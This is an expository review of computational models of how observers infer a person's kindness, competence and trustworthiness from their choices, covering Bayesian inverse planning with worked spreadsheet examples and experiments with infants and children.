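# Computational models of how observers infer an agent's character from its choices

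## What an observer does when judging character from a choice

People judge each other's character largely from the choices they see each other make. For example, they think better of someone who gives up a Saturday to help a friend move house than of someone who declines to. Since the mid-2000s, cognitive scientists have built computational models of such judgements. In these models, an observer reasons backwards from a choice to the sort of person likely to have made it, given what the person gave up and what the choice could bring. Related models describe the person choosing, the actor, who can foresee the observer's reasoning and choose with the impression in mind.

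Suppose Maria asks two colleagues to help her repair a broken spreadsheet. Ruth built the spreadsheet and could fix it in five minutes. Tom has hardly used the program and would need all afternoon. If both say no, many people would think worse of Ruth than of Tom, although they gave the same answer.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, explain such judgements with three quantities. The reward is what an outcome is worth to someone. The cost is what it takes to get there, in time, effort or even reputation. Utility is the reward minus the cost, and observers assume that people act when the utility is positive and prefer the option where it is highest. If Ruth cares about Maria, Maria's relief can be a reward for her too. Ruth's refusal implies that this relief was worth less to her than five minutes, which suggests she has little goodwill toward Maria.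 Tom's refusal implies only that Maria's relief was worth less to him than an afternoon. That could be true whether he can't stand Maria or likes her a good deal, so the observer learns very little about him.

If both had said yes, the observer would have learned more about Tom. Almost anyone will spare five minutes, for all sorts of reasons, but someone who gives up an afternoon must want the result quite badly.

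The models also assume that people take better options more often than worse ones, but not every time, because people misjudge their own interests and waver when two options are close in value. The usual version of this assumption is the softmax choice rule. If everyone always took the best option, one refusal of a five-minute favour would prove that Ruth cared almost nothing about Maria's trouble. But a kind Ruth would seldom refuse so small a favour, though she occasionally would, so a sensible observer lowers her opinion of Ruth while remaining uncertain about her character.

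How much an observer changes her view of someone's character after seeing a choice depends on her prior, which is what she believed beforehand. Her updated belief is called the posterior. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem that links the two, gives more weight to an explanation if it was already plausible and would have made the observed event likely. Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, a review of the field, gives the example of a parent who hears a wet smack from the kitchen and concludes that a child has dropped an egg. Eggs are plausible things to drop in a kitchen, and they make that noise when they land. A water balloon would make the same noise but is rarely found in a kitchen, while bread is often dropped there but doesn't land with a smack.

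The same reasoning can explain why people forgive in a friend what they hold against a stranger. Cushman points out that leniency towards a rude friend can come from a different prior, and not only from favouritism, since years of good manners are also evidence. Someone who has watched Ruth help people for ten years will look for another explanation of her refusal, perhaps a deadline, while a new colleague has no earlier evidence to weigh against it.

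Everyone in the office knows who built the spreadsheet, but often an observer can't see the costs any better than the motives. A refusal then has two possible explanations, little goodwill or a high cost, and she has to weigh them together. If she is sure that Tom would gladly do Maria a favour, his refusal suggests that he finds spreadsheets hard. The same "no" can therefore count against a person's kindness or ability, depending on what the observer already believes. She may also misjudge someone because people act on the costs they expect, and Ruth may have expected the repair to take all day. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that an observer may also be unfair because she assumes that a task is as easy for others as it is for her, or overlooks that someone meant to help but planned badly.

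### Traits and momentary goals

An observer who works out that Tom wants to finish his own report by five o'clock has inferred a goal, which explains what he does that afternoon but will be gone by the next day. A trait is a cause that the observer expects to carry over to new situations, such as a request from someone other than Maria on another day. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, make a similar distinction between general preferences, which a person keeps across situations, and goals, which a person forms afresh in each. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, people expect similar behaviour in similar situations when they attribute an action to a stable cause, but not when they attribute it to a passing one.

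Observers infer traits because traits help predict later choices. Maria needs to know whom to ask next week, and knowing about Tom's five o'clock deadline won't help her decide. But a single choice seldom shows whether a trait or a mood caused it. Ruth's refusal is equally consistent with a lasting indifference to other people and with a bad morning. To tell which it was, the observer must see Ruth choose again, preferably in different circumstances, or know enough about her morning to rule out one explanation.

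Much of the research on such judgements concerns kindness, competence and trustworthiness. The models represent kindness as the weight that a person puts on someone else's reward relative to their own. If Ruth's weight is close to zero, she considers only her own five minutes. If it is negative, she will make an effort to leave Maria worse off. Competence affects how much effort an action takes, which is why the repair is easy for Ruth and hard for Tom.

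Cushman includes trustworthiness among the lasting dispositions to which researchers have extended Bayesian models, but it has no obvious place of its own in the sum of rewards and costs. A trustworthy colleague does what she said she would do, even after it becomes inconvenient and even when nobody will check. This requires some concern for the people who rely on her and, in most jobs, the ability to deliver, so an observer can doubt her word on either ground.

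### From attribution theory to inverse planning

Psychologists described these inferences in words long before anyone computed them. The central figure is Fritz Heider. *Fritz Heider*, a biographical essay by Malle and Ickes (2000), traces his approach to his doctoral thesis on how people perceive physical objects. When a watch ticks, the air vibrates and moves the eardrum, but the listener hears a watch because they reconstruct the object from its effects. Heider called this reconstruction attribution and later applied the idea to people, whose wishes and abilities an observer has to reconstruct from their behaviour. His book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) set out the network of ordinary concepts that people use to do this, including "can", "want" and "ought".

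The book had little effect for almost a decade. According to Reisenzein and Rudolph's *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, it reached most psychologists through a few influential readers, who took from it what they could use. Two of them, Edward Jones and Keith Davis, published a theory in 1965 of how observers infer a disposition from an act. Under its law of noncommon effects, observers focus on what the chosen option brings that the alternatives would not. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of someone who cancels a holiday to volunteer at a shelter, from which the observer concludes that this person puts helping others above personal enjoyment. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues would call the lost holiday a cost and reach much the same conclusion.

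Jones and Davis also considered whether the actor had been free to do otherwise. According to Jones and Harris (1967), observers take someone to believe the opinion he expresses when he seems to have expressed it freely. Harold Kelley generalised this in 1967 as the discounting principle, by which an observer should hesitate to credit one cause when another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare the actor to a balloon. If it rises on a windy day, nobody can be certain that it contains helium. Tom's inexperience is another plausible cause of his choice, so the observer discounts the idea that he was unwilling. Similarly, the presence of an audience can be another plausible cause of a generous act.

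The principle often fails to describe what people do. Observers often attribute behaviour to a lasting disposition even when the situation explains it completely. Gilbert and Malone call this tendency the correspondence bias and count it among the most fundamental phenomena in social psychology. It remains a problem for any model in which observers weigh circumstances correctly.

Historians of the field also complain that Heider's successors narrowed his theory. According to Malle and Ickes, Heider counted motives and intentions among a person's dispositions and cared most about the distinction between intentional and unintentional acts. Later researchers mostly asked whether the person or the situation had caused an act, and by "the person" they tended to mean personality traits. Knobe and Malle note that "dispositional" can still mean either any factor inside the person or only a stable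 one. A trait such as unkindness can explain Ruth's refusal only through what she wanted and how burdensome she thought the favour would be, and a theory that infers traits directly from acts leaves out those desires and beliefs.

Attribution theory also wasn't quantitative. An observer can use the discounting principle to work out which way to adjust her opinion of Tom, but not by how much, or how much less to excuse him if the repair would have taken him an hour.

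Inverse planning filled both gaps. In computer science, planning means working out which actions will achieve a goal most efficiently. Baker and colleagues proposed that observers have a model of how other people plan and run it in reverse, inferring the goal from the actions. They compare this to vision, which scientists sometimes describe as graphics in reverse. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and the eye and brain recover the scene from the image. The underlying idea was older. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people expect one another to pursue their desires efficiently given their beliefs, and the psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues had credited infants with a simpler version that doesn't involve beliefs. Some years earlier, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had also treated the problem as one of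 inverting a model of rational action. The name "inverse planning" appears in the title of a later conference paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*.

Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder than planning behaviour to reach a goal, because many goals fit the same behaviour. The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may simply be erratic. To choose among these explanations, a computer program needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each goal and a penalty for every step, all of which a verbal theory can leave vague. Once these are specified, the program calculates the probability of each goal at each point along the woman's path, and researchers can compare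 those probabilities with the ratings of people who watched the same scene.

The early models inferred simple goals, such as reaching a marked spot in a maze. They assigned every agent the same cost for a step of a given length, so they could not represent differences in competence. They could not represent kindness either, until *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to agents who want to help or obstruct each other. The naïve utility calculus then made costs central. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues separate what all agents share from what differs between them, a distinction also made in the conference paper *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues. Everyone finds a long walk more tiring than a short one, but some people mind walking far more than others do. An observer who allows for the shared part can attribute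 the rest to the individual, which is where Ruth and Tom differ in the spreadsheet example.

"Naïve" in this name describes the observer's theory of other people. Economists have shown many times that people do not maximise utility in the way textbooks once supposed, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept this. They claim that people expect each other to roughly maximise utility, and that this expectation is good enough for daily life, just as people's intuitive physics is good enough for catching a ball even though it is not correct. Cushman notes that exact Bayesian calculation is usually far too laborious for a real mind, which probably relies on approximations and shortcuts. Even a model that matched people's ratings perfectly would therefore not show how people arrive at them.

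### The actor's side and the kinds of evidence

Edward Jones spent four decades studying how people form impressions of each other and how they control the impressions others form of them, according to *Edward E. Jones*, a profile from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Computational work has also moved from the first question to the second. An actor who understands how observers reason can use that to choose an action. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on computer animation, describes a baby who wants a cupcake and has some candy nearby. If the baby took the most efficient route, an onlooker might think it wanted the candy. An actor playing the baby would take a less efficient route that makes the cupcake the obvious target. Ruth might be doing something similar if she spent five minutes on Maria's spreadsheet mainly because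 the head of department was in the room.

Evidence on the two halves of the question comes from several kinds of research. Theorists derive mathematically what an ideal observer should conclude from a given choice, and which choice would leave a given impression. Studies of infants and children provide evidence on how early people begin to take costs into account. With adults, researchers compare judgements of a person after one or a few choices with a model's predictions, and in longer experiments they track how an opinion changes over many choices. Other studies examine choices made under observation, when actors have a reason to manage the impression they leave and observers may suspect them of doing so. Researchers also build the proposed reasoning into artificial agents, including animated characters and language models, to test whether it produces the behaviour, or the impression, that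 the theory predicts.

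## The theory of the observer: working back from a choice to a trait

To judge Ruth by her refusal, an observer needs some idea of how people decide whether to help. Models of these judgements usually add one term to the reward and cost of the naïve utility calculus. The utility of an action is then

U = r − c + λb

where r is what the action brings the actor, c is what it costs the actor, and b is what it is worth to the other person. The weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) stands for the actor's concern for others. If Ruth's λ is 1, Maria's gains matter to her as much as her own, and at 0.5 they matter half as much.

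The benefit b can take two forms. *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra, 2023) defines helping as an attempt to raise another agent's utility by increasing the reward of what that agent is trying to do or reducing its cost. Bringing Maria lunch and saving her an hour's work both count.

If Ruth gains nothing from the repair, r is 0, and an actor who never erred would help whenever λ was greater than c/b. Qi and Vul, in *A Measure of Welfare Tradeoff Ratio for Fine-grained Investigation of Reciprocity*, give the example of someone who chooses $2 for herself and $8 for another person over $5 for herself and $2 for the other. She gives up $3 so that the other person can have $6 more, so her λ (which they call the welfare trade-off ratio) must be above 0.5. A single choice between two options shows only which side of a threshold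 λ is on, so an observer needs several choices to narrow its range.

The softmax rule replaces this sharp threshold with a slope. An actor chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where T, the temperature, measures how erratic people are. When the alternative to helping is doing nothing, with a utility of 0, the rule becomes

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/T))

At a temperature close to 0, the actor nearly always chooses the better option, and at a very high temperature she chooses almost at random. Many papers use β for 1/T.

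The observer then applies Bayes' rule to each possible value of λ:

P(λ | help) = P(help | λ) × P(λ) / P(help)

P(λ) is her prior. P(help) is the overall chance of help, averaged over every value of λ that she considers possible.

### A favour worth 4

Suppose the repair is worth 4 to Maria and brings the helper nothing. It costs Ruth 1 and Tom 3, and the temperature is 1. The observer thinks that each colleague's λ is 0, 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, so her average estimate starts at 0.5. She is a naive observer, which means she assumes that nobody is choosing in order to impress her. (For an actor who was, the utility would need a further term.)

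| Cost | λ | Utility of helping | Chance of helping | Belief after help | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ruth) | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.269 | 0.138 | 0.698 |
| 1 (Ruth) | 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.731 | 0.374 | 0.257 |
| 1 (Ruth) | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.953 | 0.488 | 0.045 |
| 3 (Tom) | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.488 |
| 3 (Tom) | 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.269 | 0.257 | 0.374 |
| 3 (Tom) | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.138 |

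Because the three values of λ are equally likely beforehand, the observer can update her beliefs by dividing each chance by the total for that actor's choice. Ruth's chances of helping are 0.269, 0.731 and 0.953, which add up to 1.953, so if she helps, the probability that her λ is 0 becomes 0.269/1.953, or 0.138. The observer's average estimate of Ruth's λ becomes 0 × 0.138 + 0.5 × 0.374 + 1 × 0.488, or about 0.68. If Ruth refuses, it falls to about 0.17. For Tom, the same calculation gives about 0.83 if he helps and 0.32 if he refuses.

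Tom's help therefore raises the observer's opinion by 0.33 and Ruth's by only 0.18, while Ruth's refusal lowers it by 0.33 and Tom's by only 0.18. Help counts for more in an actor's favour when it is hard to give, and refusal counts for more against the actor when helping would have been easy. This is because the observer expected Ruth to help (the average of her three chances is 65%) and Tom to refuse, and people learn little from what they already expected. The exact symmetry depends on these numbers, but the less likely answer always moves the observer's estimate further, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each was, must average out to the old one.

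Hardly anyone would help at a cost of 10, so a refusal would leave the estimate at 0.50. Helping would raise it to about 0.93. No higher cost would raise the estimate noticeably further, because under the softmax rule an actor with a λ of 0.5 would also, very occasionally, help by mistake.

### The λ term in published models

In Ullman and colleagues' *Help or Hinder*, a helper's utility is a weight times the reward it expects the other agent to get, minus the cost of its own move. The weight is the same quantity as λ, and it is negative for a hinderer. The utility has no r term, since an agent with a social goal wants nothing for itself.

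Twenty adults watched 24 scenes in which a large and a small shape moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small shape was trying to reach one of these. The large shape might want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder the small one, and it could push both the small shape and a boulder. The viewers judged the large shape's goal at four points in each scene. The researchers also built a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as how far each shape was from the flower, and fitted it to the viewers' answers. It did slightly better than inverse planning at judging whether the large shape wanted the flower or the tree. It did worse on helping and hindering, where its correlations with people's judgements were 0.67 and 0.66, against 0.86 and 0.81 for inverse planning. When the researchers fitted it to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes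 with one, the correlation was only 0.42. The inverse planning model was also partly tuned, since the researchers chose the ranges of its settings to suit these scenes.

People's judgments of one scene differed from the inverse planning model's. The small shape was already close to the flower when the large one came up, pushed it one step nearer and went off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. In the model it was not, because the small shape would have got there anyway and the push took effort. Ullman and colleagues mention the related problem that people often help with things that have almost no chance of succeeding. In both cases b is close to 0, so under the formula an agent has no reason to help, however large λ is.

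*Help or Hinder* treats helping as one of four possible goals and averages over how strongly the helper cares. *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships* (Jern and Kemp, 2014) instead uses the weights to define relationships. Its actor, Alice, maximises wA·uA + γ·wB·uB, where uA and uB are what an option is worth to her and to Bob. The weights wA and wB add up to 1, and γ is +1 if she wishes Bob well and −1 if she wishes him ill. Dividing by wA gives the formula above, with λ = γ·wB/wA. Equal weights give λ = 1 if she wishes him well and λ = −1 if she wishes him ill. If Alice gives no weight to herself, λ is infinite, so the original notation suits this case better.

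| Relationship | λ in the basic version | λ in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | above 0 | above 1 |
| Strangers | between −1 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Enemies | below 0 | between −1 and 0 |

In one experiment, Alice picked one of two kinds of candy for both herself and Bob. Eighty people learned three of four facts and judged the remaining one: which candy Alice liked, which she thought Bob liked, which she picked, and whether the two were friends, strangers or enemies. The predictions of the basic version of the model correlated with the average answers at 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a version that did not distinguish between relationships.

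Some answers still differed from the predictions. If Alice and her enemy Bob both liked the same candy, the basic version gave her an even chance of picking it, but people expected her to pick it even though that would please Bob too. Jern and Kemp added three assumptions for such cases, which raised the correlation from 0.91 to 0.96. They took these assumptions from the same answers, so 0.91 is the better measure of how well the model predicts people's answers. The revised version also assumes that friends care more about each other's candy than about their own, which may not hold for more valuable things.

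Averages can also hide differences between people. Blank, Kemp and Jern (2017), in *A study of how people infer social relationships from people's behavior*, compared several models and found that none accounted well for most participants. *Inferring other people’s relationships by observing their social interactions* extends the 2014 model to two people who both make choices.

The developmental psychologist Lindsey Powell proposed in 2022 that infants may already understand social ties in a similar way, as one person adopting another's utility as part of their own. Davis, Carlson and colleagues credit the formula in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (2023) to Powell and to Jern and Kemp. The formula gives the actor's reward and the other person's reward separate weights between 0 and 1, and λ is again the weight on the other person's reward divided by the weight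 on the actor's own. Someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 has the same λ as someone with weights of 1 and 1, but cares much less about the outcome, so under the softmax rule that person's choices are much closer to random.

### Unable or unwilling

Competence enters the formula through c. The observer knew that the repair was easy for Ruth and hard for Tom, but doesn't know how hard it would be for Sam, a new colleague, and thinks Sam's c is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Suppose Maria asks Sam, and Sam says no.

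She now has to consider six combinations of λ and cost, one for each row of the first table. In each row, the chance of a refusal is 1 minus the chance of helping. The six chances of refusal add up to 3.00, and the rows with a cost of 3 contribute 1.95 of that. The probability that Sam finds such repairs hard therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.65, while the estimate of Sam's λ falls from 0.50 to 0.27. That estimate drops to 0.17 if she later learns that the repair would have been easy for Sam, and rises to 0.32 if she learns that it would have been hard.

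Her conclusion about Sam's ability depends on what she thinks of Sam's goodwill. If she were certain that Sam's λ was 1, her probability that the task was hard would rise to 0.85 after the refusal. If she were certain that λ was 0, it would rise only to 0.57, since someone who didn't care about Maria would probably have refused an easy task too. The same difficulty arises with donations when the observer can't see how rich the donor is, because giving the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person.

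An observer who only sees Sam turn down the same favour repeatedly can't tell some explanations apart. If λ is 0 and the cost is 1, helping has a utility of −1. If λ is 0.5 and the cost is 3, the utility is 2 − 3, which is also −1. A callous expert and a fairly kind novice will therefore refuse equally often, so the observer has to see Sam in a different situation to distinguish them.

She could wait until Maria needs the repair more. If it became worth 8 to Maria, the expert's utility would stay at −1, but the novice's would rise to 1, and the novice's chance of helping would rise from 27% to 73%. She could also watch Sam repair a spreadsheet of his own, where concern for others plays no part. Offering to pay Sam wouldn't separate the two explanations, because a payment worth 2 would raise both utilities to 1.

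Jara-Ettinger and colleagues apply similar reasoning in their paper on cookies. If an observer knows what an agent wants and the agent doesn't go after it, the observer can take this as a sign that it was too hard to get. A good way to test whether someone can climb is therefore to put the treat they prefer on a tall box and the other treat on a short one. If the treats were swapped, good and bad climbers would both go to the short box. Most of the five- and six-year-olds set up the test correctly. A later version of the model infers costs and rewards together, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that it matches people's judgements better than models that only infer goals.

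### Trustworthiness as a forecast

When Maria asks whether she can trust Tom, she is asking about a choice he hasn't made yet. She can predict that choice from her beliefs about his λ. For each value of λ, she multiplies the chance that he would help in the new situation by the probability she gives that value, then adds up the results.

Suppose Tom did the repair for Maria at a cost of 3. Her estimate of the chance that he would do a favour costing him 1 rises from 65% to 0.045 × 0.269 + 0.257 × 0.731 + 0.698 × 0.953, or about 86%. Ruth's low-cost help is a weaker guide to what Ruth would do at a higher cost. It raises the chance that she would do a favour costing 3 from 35% to only 46%, so Maria could like Ruth and still hesitate to rely on her for anything difficult.

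This calculation assumes that λ stays the same. If Maria thought there was an even chance that Tom had merely been in a good mood, in which case his λ next week would be unrelated to his λ today, her forecast would be about 76%, halfway between 65% and 86%.

It also assumes that Tom succeeds at whatever he attempts. If he knows he has only a 50% chance of completing the new favour, its expected benefit is 2 instead of 4, so he has less reason to try. Maria should then expect about a 65% chance that he tries and about a 33% chance that he succeeds, even if she thinks as highly of his intentions as before.

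In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides tested whether people make forecasts like these. Participants imagined ten acquaintances who each chose between taking money for themselves and letting the participant have a different sum. Participants saw two decisions by each acquaintance and predicted five more. The money was imaginary, and participants knew that a computer had generated the acquaintances.

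Five of the acquaintances gave both times. Each gave up $14 in total and, apart from a slip in one case, provided $125, but the amounts were split differently between the two decisions. One acquaintance gave up $29 so that the participant could have $29. The total was still $14 because not giving in the other decision would have meant losing $15. Another gave up $5 so that the participant could have $35. An ideal Bayesian observer estimates λ at 1.53 for the first and 1.04 for the second. The other five took the money both times, each gaining $60 in total and depriving the participant of $35. One of them took $1 when the participant could have had $35 instead, and the ideal observer estimates that acquaintance's λ at −0.49.

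Participants made different predictions for different givers, and for different takers, so they weren't merely adding up what they received. Across the 50 predictions, their average answers correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.978 in an online sample and 0.988 in a student sample. For a typical participant in the online sample, the correlation was 0.86. Participants' predictions were less extreme than the ideal observer's and distinguished somewhat more sharply between givers and takers. The task involved only λ, since handing over money takes no skill and nothing suggested that the acquaintances might change.

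### One person's trait or one relationship

The formula has a single weight, λ, but the same person will drive a friend to the airport at six in the morning and not a neighbour. Quillien and colleagues accept that the weight depends on who the other person is. If so, an observer who sees someone help a friend has learned how much weight the actor gives that friend, and may be wrong to expect the same kindness herself.

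Pepe, Woo and colleagues, in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, illustrate the problem with two women. One runs after a stranger who has dropped a wallet, and the other helps someone carry boxes into a house. You might ask the first to watch your computer in a café, but you probably wouldn't ask the second to help you move unless she was your friend. Thomas, in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, varies the wallet story. If a man returns a stranger's wallet, an observer may expect him to be kind to people in general. If he and the owner are both wearing Red Sox hats and he says "Go Red Sox", she may expect him to be kind to other fans. If he and the owner had kissed beforehand, she learns little about how he treats anyone else.

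One reply is to split λ into a general part, which an actor brings to every encounter, and a part that applies only to one person or group. If the observer's beliefs about the two parts are independent and normally distributed, her estimate of each part shifts in proportion to how uncertain she was about it. If she was equally unsure about how Ruth treats people in general and how Ruth feels about Maria, half of what she learns from the refusal applies to everyone else. People seldom have particular feelings about a stranger, so if Ruth had refused a stranger, nearly all of what the observer learned would apply to everyone else.

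Davis and colleagues allow for either reading of their weights and tested both, but which reading people start with is a separate question. Pepe and colleagues found that infants expected a helper to help the same character again but had no such expectation about a new character. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues see no obvious reason why infants should assume that helping one individual reveals a broad disposition, and suggest that infants may watch such scenes mainly to learn who is connected to whom.

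### When the actor is mistaken

Ullman and colleagues assumed that agents know how their world works, which they call a simplification. Real people are often wrong about what their choices will do. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) gives the example of someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it, which is cruel if they knew about the lunch but an honest mistake if they thought the bag was empty.

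The usual reply is to put the actor's beliefs into the formula instead of the facts. In Jern and Kemp's model, Bob's payoff is whatever Alice thinks it is. Suppose the lunch in the bag is worth 4 to its owner, and the actor neither gains nor loses anything by throwing the bag away. If the actor knew what was in it, the observer's estimate of λ falls from 0.50 to 0.12. The estimate stays at 0.50 if the actor thought the bag was empty, because λ then had no effect on how likely the actor was to throw it away. Similarly, if Ruth thought the repair was worth only 1 to Maria, her refusal lowers the estimate to 0.44 instead of 0.17.

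However, ignorance isn't always a complete excuse. In one of their experiments, Davis and colleagues assume that people who care about someone are more likely to find out what that person likes. In this report's notation, they make the probability that an actor knows nothing about the other person's tastes proportional to 1/(1 + λ). An observer who shares this assumption will think slightly less of Ruth for not knowing how much the spreadsheet mattered.

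An actor can also have accurate beliefs and still choose badly. The softmax rule allows for mistakes but makes worse ones less likely, so it can't easily explain a serious blunder by someone with good intentions. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, instead modelled agents who plan only a few steps ahead, occasionally confuse one goal with another, and sometimes make a wrong move. In one of their puzzles, an agent that wants a red gem uses its key on the first of two doors and then can't open the second. People recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door. A standard softmax observer assumes that the agent has planned the whole route, so its estimate shifted away from the red gem and towards a yellow one that needed no key.

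The new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 over all 16 scenes of this puzzle, more strongly than the simpler models' did, although it did slightly worse on scenes where the agent had only made a wrong move. The study was about goals, not character. But if Tom deleted half of Maria's spreadsheet while trying to fix it, an observer who expected only softmax errors could easily take him for a saboteur.

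### Different utilities behind the same choice

Even if the actor makes no mistakes, an observer can infer from a choice only that its total utility was high enough. Suppose Sam repairs a spreadsheet for Maria, at a cost of 1. If Sam enjoys fixing spreadsheets (r = 2) but doesn't care about Maria (λ = 0), the utility is 1. If Sam gets no pleasure from it (r = 0) but cares about Maria (λ = 0.5), the utility is also 1. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a scene that researchers often show to infants. One puppet opens a box that another has been struggling with, but the helper may simply have wanted the box open.

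Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that, in their theory, an action can be a pleasure in itself and an outcome can be a burden. They argue that people assume by default that actions take effort and outcomes bring the reward, and consider other possibilities only when this assumption can't explain what they see. In Bayesian terms, the default is a prior. It lets an observer choose between explanations, but it can also lead her to credit Sam with kindness for repairing someone's spreadsheet when Sam only enjoyed the work. She could judge better by finding out whether Sam also repairs spreadsheets that nobody needs.

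The observer must also assume something about how rewards add up. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, an actor takes some treats from a shared supply of two kinds and leaves the rest for someone else. The researchers assumed that each further treat of the same kind is worth less than the one before. They had first assumed that a second donut was worth as much as the first, which made leaving two donuts exactly as considerate as leaving a donut and a cupcake if the actor didn't know the other person's tastes. They changed this because earlier studies had found that people consider it more thoughtful to leave a choice.

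An observer's judgment also depends on how they think people make errors. Quillien and colleagues assumed that people misjudge the ratio between what they would give up and what the other person would gain, rather than using the softmax rule. On this view, an actor is as likely to give up $1 so that someone else gets $2 as to give up $100 so that someone else gets $200. Under the softmax rule, with a λ of 1, a temperature of 1 and utility measured in dollars, the chance of giving is 73% in the first case and practically 100% in the second. Two observers with different assumptions about errors could therefore disagree about how bad the same high-stakes refusal was.

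Some actions are hard to explain by adding up two people's rewards. Thomas describes someone who bows, steps aside for another person and then walks on. An observer who knows only about goals and costs will find this irrational, and one who puts it down to kindness will miss that the bow expresses a difference in rank. Jern and Kemp also note that social norms influence choices in ways that go beyond the costs and benefits to the people affected. A modeller could add a term for the value of doing what is expected, but then the observer would have one more unknown to infer from the same choice.

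## Experiments with infants and children

Ten-month-olds can't rate a person's kindness on a scale, so researchers infer what infants think from where they look and what they reach for. Infants are worth studying because they have had little chance to learn from how other people talk about praise and blame. If they already weigh effort against reward when they watch others, they can't have learned to do so from such talk.

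### Looking and choosing

In a looking-time experiment, an infant watches similar scenes several times and then sees two new endings, while a researcher times how long the infant looks at each. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. If a group looks reliably longer at one ending, the infants can tell the two apart and probably expected the other one, though they may not approve of either.

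In a forced-choice experiment, a child sees two characters side by side and reaches for one, or answers a question such as which is nicer. If children chose at random, about half would pick each character. A reliable departure from half shows a preference, but researchers have to infer the reason for it from the design of the scenes. The choice also doesn't show how strong a child's preference is, because the child would reach for the same character whether the preference was slight or strong.

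Some researchers combine the two methods by showing both characters at once and timing how long the infant looks at each. Here they interpret longer looking as a sign of liking, whereas in the first method they interpret it as a sign of surprise.

### What an agent will pay to reach a goal

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) used the first method with 80 infants in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In their first experiment, an animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but turned back at a medium barrier. To reach another character, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a tall one. It therefore reached both characters equally often. If jumping the three barriers took 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, reaching the first character was worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent, and reaching the second was worth between 2 and 3.

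The infants then saw the agent standing on level ground, equally far from both characters, and approaching one of them. They looked longer when the agent chose the character it had previously made less effort to reach. The other two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the ground.

| What made the action costly | Infants | Looking time, less valued goal | Looking time, more valued goal | Effect (standard deviations) |
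|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The experiments varied the scenery to rule out simpler cues. All the jumps over barriers took the same time, so higher jumps also covered more distance at greater speed, and infants might have responded to either. The ramps controlled for both. The gaps removed the upward climb that the barriers and ramps had in common. Liu and colleagues also compared their full model with simpler ones based on costs alone, rewards alone or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for both these results and those of earlier infant studies.

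Infants could still have reached the right answer without subtracting the agent's effort from its reward. When a medium obstacle was in the way, the agent went to one character but not the other, so infants could have compared only those two scenes. They could also have used a rule such as "it likes whatever it faces the bigger obstacle for", which fits all three experiments. Either strategy would make infants sensitive to effort. The experiments tested only physical effort, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants treat risk or mental effort in the same way.

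The infants here inferred how much an agent wanted to reach someone. The agent never helped anyone, so the results don't bear directly on λ.

Older children can answer questions, which allows more specific tests. In the first experiment of their paper on cookies, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told five- and six-year-olds that a tall box was hard for the puppet Ernie to climb and that a short box was easy. Ernie took the banana when both treats were on the short box, and the watermelon when the banana was on the tall box. He had chosen each treat once, yet 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. When the treats lay on the table beside the boxes, so that neither was harder to get, only 7 of 16 picked the corresponding treat.

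In another experiment in that paper, children had to infer ability from preferences and choices. They learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. Grover had no reason to climb, but Cookie Monster did, and 12 of 16 children concluded that Cookie Monster couldn't climb. In a version with clovers and daisies, where Grover had the stronger preference, 13 of 16 picked Grover. Both puppets made the same choice, so the children could not have inferred the answer from the actions alone.

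### Refusing when it would be easy to help

Ruth and Tom both refused to fix Maria's spreadsheet, but the refusal counted more against Ruth because helping would have been easier for her. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013), in *Not so innocent*, gave small children a similar comparison. One puppet pressed a button and a toy immediately played music, while the other needed six to eight attempts. A researcher then held out both puppets and asked the child which one they would rather play with.

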